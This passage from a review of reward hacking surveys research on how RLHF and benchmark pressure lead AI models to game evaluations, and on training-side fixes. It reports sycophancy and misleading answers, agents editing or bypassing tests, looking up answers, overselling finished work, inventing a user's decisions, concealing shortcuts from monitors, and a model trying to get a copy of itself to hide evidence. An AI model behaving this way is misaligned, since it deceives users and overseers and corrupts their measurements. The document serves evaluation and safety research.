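The researchers had written the product tables, so they could score each purchase. A product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When the customer gave a rating straight after the conversation, ratings rose throughout training while the average purchase score fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models were 8K, when none were.

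Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer learn how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant. Both the ratings and the value of the purchases rose. The customer had gained this information but was no more skilled or patient than before. In a separate study, real people made better choices with assistants trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top rating, but four kinds of misleading language became more common, including vague "weasel words" and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements.

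### Agreement, length and confidence

Some features make people approve of an answer whether or not it is correct. The best documented is agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of human preference data collected by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing answers to score well on models of these preferences sometimes made the answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

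Wen and colleagues cite older studies, from 2023, in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. In another study from that year, a model trained on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer answers of lower quality.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares advice from a language model with advice from people. The model's messages were roughly four times as long, and participants rated the model as more persuasive, likeable and reliable. The number of messages in a conversation did not affect whether the adviser succeeded. These results don't establish whether longer messages are more persuasive, because the model differed from the human advisers in many other ways.

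The experiment found a clearer difference in how trust built up. A record of helpful advice made the model more persuasive, but not the human advisers. Being right gave the clearest advantage to the human advisers. If raters behave the same way, a model that does well on questions they can check may gain undeserved trust on questions they can't.

### Too little time, too little skill or better persuasion?

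Judges might accept a wrong answer because they are rushed, because they don't know enough, or because training has made the model's errors more convincing. More time would solve only the first problem, and hiring experts might solve only the second.

The rise that Wen and colleagues measured must have come from a change in the model's answers. A shortage of time or skill can't explain it by itself, because the judges came from the same pool and had the same time limit before and after the model's training. They didn't put in less effort either. The reading judges used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

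Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and showed judges the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. In the reading task, this training did not reward better explanations, and the judges often said they were unsure. The comparison suggests that the faulty rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

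More time might reduce the effect, because judges who could read the whole passage might not be misled by a persuasive argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the judges had only three minutes. Wen and colleagues never varied that limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain with more time.

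In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI system that contained deliberate errors. The time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Their accuracy was much lower, at 31 percent, on errors that required them to understand the concepts behind the rules, and people who took longer overall made more unnecessary corrections. This suggests that they lacked understanding rather than time. But the researchers compared people who worked at different speeds, and some may have been slow because they were confused. Randomly giving some people more time would be a better test.

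Experts also miss many errors in AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that evaluates videos of teaching. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44 percent of them and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct output. Even when experts noticed an error, they often didn't reconsider their own ratings. They revised their ratings in 21 percent of cases where the system was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. The experts missed errors even though nobody had trained the system to make them persuasive. The judges in Wen's experiment had likewise accepted between 30 and 47 percent of the wrong answers before RLHF began.

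None of these experiments varied the judges' time and skill together with the model's training. A study could do so by randomly assigning different time limits to experts and novices and showing them answers from before and after training. It would also have to give the reward model the full passage, or the result would be open to the same objection as Wen's.

The experiments used few judges. In the programming task, nine of the ten judges made more errors after the model was trained, but the average increase was only just statistically significant. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed applicants who did poorly in practice rounds, including some who just agreed with the model, so ordinary raters might be easier to fool. The language models had only about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model could argue better for a wrong answer, but it would also be right more often, and these experiments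 don't show which effect would matter more.

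## Benchmark scores and coding agents in use

Wen and colleagues trained small models to study the effects of training on human approval. Developers and buyers of commercial AI systems mostly rely on benchmark scores instead. Many benchmarks now test *coding agents*, language models that can run commands, edit files and test their own programs.

A benchmark score can misrepresent a system's skill in three ways. *Gaming*, or reward hacking, happens when the system exploits a shortcut, such as finding a file that contains the answers. In a *leak*, the system's training text included the answers, so it may remember them. A *faulty test* grades honest work incorrectly. Gaming and leaks raise the score without improving the skill. Faulty tests mostly lower it, because they usually reject correct solutions, but a lax test can raise it by accepting incomplete ones. Each problem needs its own remedy.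 For example, hiding the answer file doesn't stop a model from using answers it remembers, or fix a faulty test.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent reads a report and changes the code. The benchmark then runs tests from the project's own fix, which the agent hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that looked sound. It became standard for developers to report a new model's score on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified.

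By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

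Those 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6 percent, only slightly above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so a leak let it pass a faulty test. Having seen the answer helps a model more when a test is stricter about unstated details.

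To look for other leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had been given the fix and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. The test shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

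OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. This method is good at finding tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because models pass those. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks were meant to be longer and more realistic.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision reviewed these and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

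This audit also found lax tests, which were the most common fault the engineers named in 9.4 percent of all the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. By the engineers' count, about 25 percent of the tasks had other main faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that failed those tasks and passed all the others would score about 75 percent, but the best model scored 80.3 percent. It must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks by meeting requirements that the instructions left out or misstated. It could have guessed them from the surrounding code, remembered the answer or looked it up.

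### Looking up the answer during the test

A bug in a public project usually has a public fix, and an agent with internet access can find it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happened in June 2026. He works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model and benchmark, so the company has a commercial interest in how people rate the alternatives.

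Cursor had an AI model audit the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor was not told which attempts had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions. The agent mostly found the fix on the public web, but in 9 percent of attempts it searched the project's stored history, which came with the task and included the fix.

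Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. This comparison doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, and the company had no reason to exaggerate that drop.

The 63 percent figure overstates how much the original score depended on retrieval. Retrieved answers accounted for about 55 points of that score by this measure, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without looking up the fix. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, since the block also kept the agent from reading documentation online.

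Retrieval had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Cursor ran the same test on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that uses several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Normal score | Score with answers blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
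| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the normal test, but by only 6 with the answers blocked. Someone who compared only the normal scores would have thought the newer model's improvement on this benchmark was more than twice as large as it really was.

Other developers found the same loophole. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, enough to top the leaderboard. The staff became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been finding solutions in the stored history. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that another company, Datacurve, saw Opus 4.6 and 4.7 do this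 in more than 12 percent of the attempts it reviewed. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's test, so it may have looked up answers to problems it could have solved anyway, or it may have looked up fewer answers in Cursor's setup.

In September 2026, Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* described a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro made by three Chinese research institutions. One of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 points lower when the researchers blocked four ways to game the benchmark.

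A programmer who discovers that someone has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix. Looking up a fix becomes gaming when the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can work it out itself. Jain therefore recommends that testers decide which skill they want to measure before they restrict access.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can game a leaderboard even if their models answer every question honestly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticized Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, for letting developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

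Scores depend partly on luck in the votes, so the regressional mechanism applies. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. The excess should disappear if the site ranks the chosen version only on votes it collects after the choice.

The site's operator replied that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could submit several versions. It also disputed the paper's simulations of how much the practice raises scores. Versions of a model do differ, so private testing can help a developer find the one that users prefer. But a company that can afford to prepare 27 versions still has an advantage when the rules are the same for everyone, and a version may win more votes because its answers are longer or more flattering.

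### One model, three time horizons

Testers who catch a model gaming a test must decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had to do this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

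METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid a program in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests.

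| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a test has few long tasks, a few decisions about how to count cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two.

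None of the three methods measures what the model can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task, when it may have found an easier way. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five working years.

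METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Tests designed to catch gaming

Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish a gamed pass from an honest one, so several research groups have built benchmarks that let them recognize gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for 349 SWE-bench problems to contradict the instructions, so any pass counted as cheating. One version altered a single expected result, and another added a second test that required a different result from the same code. The researchers told the agent to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop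 and explain if it found a flaw.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the problems with one altered result. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once wrote an object that would compare as equal to any text, so that it matched two different expected answers.

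The rates depended heavily on the setup. On 103 shorter programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of those with one altered result. On the contradictory version of these problems, it passed 92 percent under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On the SWE-bench problems, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54 to 9 percent. So a high rate partly reflects how a model handles conflicting demands when it has no approved way to stop, and doesn't show how often the model would game a task it could do honestly.

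In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks of that kind, such as searching a log or training a small model, each with an honest solution and some tempting shortcuts. Software recorded every command and file access, and rules applied to that record could identify shortcuts even when the final answer was correct. In one case, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, when honest work would have taken about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model but found that the checker never opened it, so it submitted an empty file with invented results.

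The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents gamed 57.1 percent of their runs. The agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid. The large difference from Thaman's rates suggests that the rate of gaming depends heavily on which shortcuts the testers make available. None of these figures can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary programming work.

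*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates coding agents on 30 projects, from a small file reader to an operating system. Each project has two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which checks individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. The second set is hidden and combines those features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

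The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the project, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to build a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) instead stored the expected output for each visible test in a table of 2,900 lines. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search software kept the lookup table because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

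Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Far more often, the agent had written parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't deliberate gaming, so most of the gap should be attributed to the lax tests. Stricter visible tests reduced the gap for a database from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

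### Do more capable models game more?

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that the evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Jain found a sharp increase across recent Claude models but not across GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models.

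These studies measured different things. Zhong and colleagues counted only successful attempts to cheat. Passing an impossible test takes skill as well as willingness to cheat, so a weak model that tried and failed would have looked honest, and the result may overstate how much more willing strong models are to cheat. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a weak model could have a large gap because it couldn't combine the features, even if it was trying to, so the result doesn't show that weak models are more willing to cheat.

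Both trends could also be real. On a task of fixed difficulty, a more capable model needs shortcuts less but is better at finding them. Thaman's harder tasks increased shortcuts among models that had shown almost none. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it solves honestly about half the time, offer the same kinds of shortcut, and count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones.

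Training also matters, apart from capability. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that started from the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 percent. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, but Thaman cautions that the models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

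### Real coding sessions

In ordinary use, where there may be no score to game, the user's proxy is often the agent's own report that the work is finished and tested. The research organization Transluce studied these reports in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), using 8,600 real sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents.

Transluce looked for two behaviors. *Overselling* means telling the user that the work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. Transluce counted a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying untested code. In SWE-chat, 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9 percent contained severe monitor evasion.

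One agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. Each time, the agent invented a choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user found out because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

The language model Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by comparing the agent's claims with the commands it had run and their results. This let Transluce see more than a user who reads only the final message. A second model then argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers reviewed disagreements while they refined the rules. These precautions reduce false alarms, but they don't catch cases that the first judge missed. If an agent ran a weak test, passed it and reported success, its claims could match the record even though the program was wrong.

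The sessions can't settle the dispute about capability either, because different models worked on different tasks for different users. Transluce warns that comparisons between the models are unreliable.

Gaming a test can also affect people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get better results.

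### Gaming that nobody detects

Most observations of AI systems in use include only the gaming that someone notices, and the rest counts as success in the score. METR's usual method counts only detected cheating attempts as failures, so even the lowest of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could be too high.

A falling number of detected cases is also hard to interpret. Suppose one model games 20 runs in 100 and its developer catches half of them. If the next model games 30 in 100 but the developer catches only a fifth, the number of known cases falls from 10 to 6, while the number of gamed runs counted as successes rises from 10 to 24.

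Jain's comparison of scores with and without access to the answers partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to identify the individual cases. But it captures only the effect of the routes to the answers that the testers thought to block. It also can't detect a leak, since a model can still remember a fix after Cursor deletes the project's history.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported misbehavior. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less cheating, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR says a pre-release test can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because checking requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

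## Changes to AI training that aim to keep the score meaningful

METR tests a model after its developer has trained it, when the model may already have learned to game tests. The developer can act earlier by changing the training. It can limit how hard training pushes the score up, use a verifier that is harder to fool, penalize shortcuts that a monitor detects, or change what the model learns from a successful shortcut.

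### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers often subtract something from the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the penalized reward as:

R(q, a) − β × log[π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)]

R(q, a) is the reward model's score for answer *a* to question *q*. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(a|q), and the starting model gives it with probability π₀(a|q). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure drift. The reward model is usually most reliable for answers like the ones it learned from, so it makes sense to keep the model in training close to them.

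But the formula treats a good answer and a shortcut alike. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 points more than any other answer, and the starting model takes it once in 1,000 answers. The policy with the highest average penalized reward multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(3/β):

| β | How often the trained model takes the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 64% |
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

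Now suppose the 3 points go to a correct solution that the starting model also finds once in 1,000 tries. The table stays the same, so a penalty strong enough to keep the shortcut rare would also stop the model from learning the solution. The penalty delays the loss of quality because each further step away from the starting model must bring more reward, but the reward model still overrates the same answers. A small bonus for a factory manager has the same drawback, since it reduces both the distortion and the manager's effort.

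Coste and colleagues measured this tradeoff in an experiment like Gao's, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the trusted score. They reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single small reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to keep the trusted score from falling, and the language model then improved much less.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a drift penalty while training a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model still learned to use a loophole in the test software that let an answer replace the function that ran the tests. A shortcut like this takes only a few lines of code, so the model may not have to drift far to adopt it.

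### When to stop training

Stopping training early also limits the optimization pressure on the score. In the earlier example of Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with *A* at 1 and *B* at 0.5, the trusted score peaks at 1.36 when the distance *d* is about 2.7. Stopping at any *d* between 2 and 4 keeps at least 90 percent of that gain, so the developer doesn't have to find the exact peak.

The training score does not show where real performance peaks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training one of Alibaba's Qwen language models to fix software bugs. The share of problems the model passed could keep rising while more and more of those passes relied on shortcuts. The share it passed without a detected shortcut fell sharply late in training. The team saw this only because it had a monitor that read the record of each attempt. A developer with such a monitor can also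 use it to correct the reward.

### Several reward models instead of one

A language model that has learned to exploit one reward model may not fool another. Coste and colleagues therefore trained *ensembles*, groups of five reward models that score the same answer. They compared three ways of combining the scores, which this example with three reward models illustrates:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
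|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools one reward model | 9, 4, 5 | 6 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores favors the answer that fools one model over the sound answer, whereas taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement favors the sound answer. None of these methods works against an answer that fools all three models.

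In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the trusted score never fell with either of the two cautious methods. With averaging, it fell when some comparisons were reversed. In that noisy setting, the ensembles raised the final trusted score by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Adding a drift penalty with a β of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, prevented the decline without noticeably reducing performance.

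Running several reward models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a design that needs less, with one large shared model and three small output layers that each produce a score. This design performed about as well as three separate reward models.

Disagreement between reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. Coste's five models learned from the same comparisons and started from copies of the same language model. They differed only in the order of the data and some random starting values, so they probably shared many errors.

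### Testing the judge

A developer can also look for a judge's weaknesses directly. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that alters superficial features of an answer, such as its formatting, and checks that the content stays the same. If the score changes a lot, the judge was rewarding those features. The test can distinguish score gains due to better content from gains that only exploit the judge.

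For language models, the researchers compared the test's results with human labels on 1,200 examples. The test had a *precision* of 74.2 percent, meaning about three quarters of the examples it flagged were gaming. It had a *recall* of 78.6 percent, so it missed about a fifth of the gaming that the annotators found. Using the test to correct training raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers by 8.3 percentage points.

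Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common gaming is. If one example in ten was gamed, the test wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the honest ones. At the same error rates, if only one answer in a hundred were gamed, one flag in five would be correct. Where the human annotators were fooled, the test's result was compared with a wrong label.

The paper also reports a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent on computer games, simulated robots and similar tasks, along with a 54.6 percent reduction in reward hacking. These figures need caution because an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives exactly the same three numbers for a different method, which combined six detectors. Two of those detectors compared the reward with the true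 objective, information that an overseer usually lacks.

Developers often discover a judge's weakness only when training exploits it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complicated code into its actions until the judging model accepted wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this. The researchers also tested their verifier on altered versions of correct actions, knowing whether each alteration should make the action wrong.

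When the Qwen Team had a judge grade web pages from their code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code. The team then gave the judge recordings of each page in use, with software clicking buttons and filling in forms, and the model produced better pages without the extra length. For larger programs, the team used an AI agent as the judge and compared its choices with the results of each project's original test suite. The agent sometimes repaired a program's bugs before grading it. With better instructions, it picked the best attempt on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent, but a still longer list of rules lowered the share to 59.6 percent. The rubric experiments showed that a better judge can't correct for a missing criterion.

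### Blocking and penalizing shortcuts

The simplest response to a known shortcut is to block it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes coding agents that, late in training, found new ways to download the original fix. The developers blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word associated with network access. After reading records of the agents' work, they concluded that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". Three months later, *The Verification Horizon* called such measures insufficient on their own, because a model that improves during training may discover shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

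*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes a search for loopholes before training begins. A separate "hack agent" attacks each training environment, the developers fix the loopholes it finds, and they repeat this until it finds no more. They also audit the model during training, which is sensible because the hack agent may have missed some.

The Qwen Team examined how its model behaved after the developers had closed many known loopholes. The model passed 60.0 percent of its attempts overall. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but passed 72.3 percent of those. It passed 41.5 percent of the attempts in which it tampered with the test software. Tampering apparently no longer helped much, although the model may also have tampered more often on hard problems, which would lower the pass rate too.

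The team then added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt for suspicious patterns, such as opening the page that contains the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. At intervals, an AI agent reviews recent attempts, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list of patterns. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench, with the total calculated from the other figures:

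| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected ("clean") | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who saw only the ordinary score would think that the monitor had made the model almost 8 points worse.

Training penalized attempts that the monitor flagged, and the same monitor was also used to identify clean passes afterwards. Detected shortcuts fell by 28.0 points and clean passes rose by 20.3. The results in the table don't show whether the model learned to solve those problems itself or switched to shortcuts that weren't on the list, since passes that used those shortcuts would also count as clean.

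Even if every clean pass was honest, the model didn't necessarily gain 20 points of skill. In Jain's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. Qwen's model may likewise have already been able to solve some of the problems on which it had taken shortcuts. Testing both versions with the answers blocked, as Cursor did, would show how much of the difference remains.

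Penalizing a model for shortcuts that a monitor detects can also teach it to conceal them instead of giving them up. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work. In Wong's programming experiment, the researchers had built the loophole and could recognize every use of it. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking when they penalized the model using a realistic monitor. They also simulated monitors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time but made their mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as the realistic ones, because random mistakes have no pattern that the model can learn to exploit.

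With the 90 percent monitor, using the loophole earned an average reward of 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25, even though only about 35 percent of those attempts succeeded. Honest attempts earn even more when they are more likely to succeed. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to training reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor.

### Telling the model that shortcuts are allowed

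Reward hacking may cause harm beyond the task where a model learns it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to exploit programming tests also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this as a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many others.

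MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented the hacking from leading to other misconduct. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. A likely explanation is that the text models first learn from associates cheating with other misconduct, so rewarding a model for cheating strengthens both. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is not cheating, so rewarding it would not strengthen the other misconduct in the same way.

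Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at the available shortcuts. In some runs, they added a statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the trained models without this statement in invented situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Another AI model read the transcripts and judged the behavior.

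Models that learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on the combined measure of misconduct, depending on the training run. Models that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as those that had never learned to hack.

The researchers also tried to establish the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. A developer who had only asked the model about its views would have expected it to score better than those runs.

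Permitting shortcuts during training doesn't repair the score, because a shortcut still earns the full reward. But it may make the model less likely to take shortcuts once the permission is gone. Nevan Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training a model to imitate programs that all used shortcuts. When the training prompts asked for the shortcut, the model later wrote more correct solutions and took fewer shortcuts than it did without the request. With two of the four requests tested, it did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to shortcuts worked much less well.

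*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar split under reinforcement learning. Two models exploited the loophole in nearly every training attempt when an instruction pointed to it, and almost stopped once the researchers removed the instruction. But a model that exploits the loophole that often gets little practice at the real task.

Other attempts to reproduce MacDiarmid's findings have given weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and, according to Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit from permission to hack. A reader commented on their post that the instruction "please hack" had produced the most misconduct on average. Golechha and colleagues replied that misconduct was too rare, and the uncertainty too large, to conclude much about permission. Another post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment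 in an RL-Only Setting*, reports that reward hacking did not lead to serious misconduct in its experiment. Whether reward hacking leads to serious misconduct may therefore depend on the model and how developers train it.

### Misconduct that returns with the right cue

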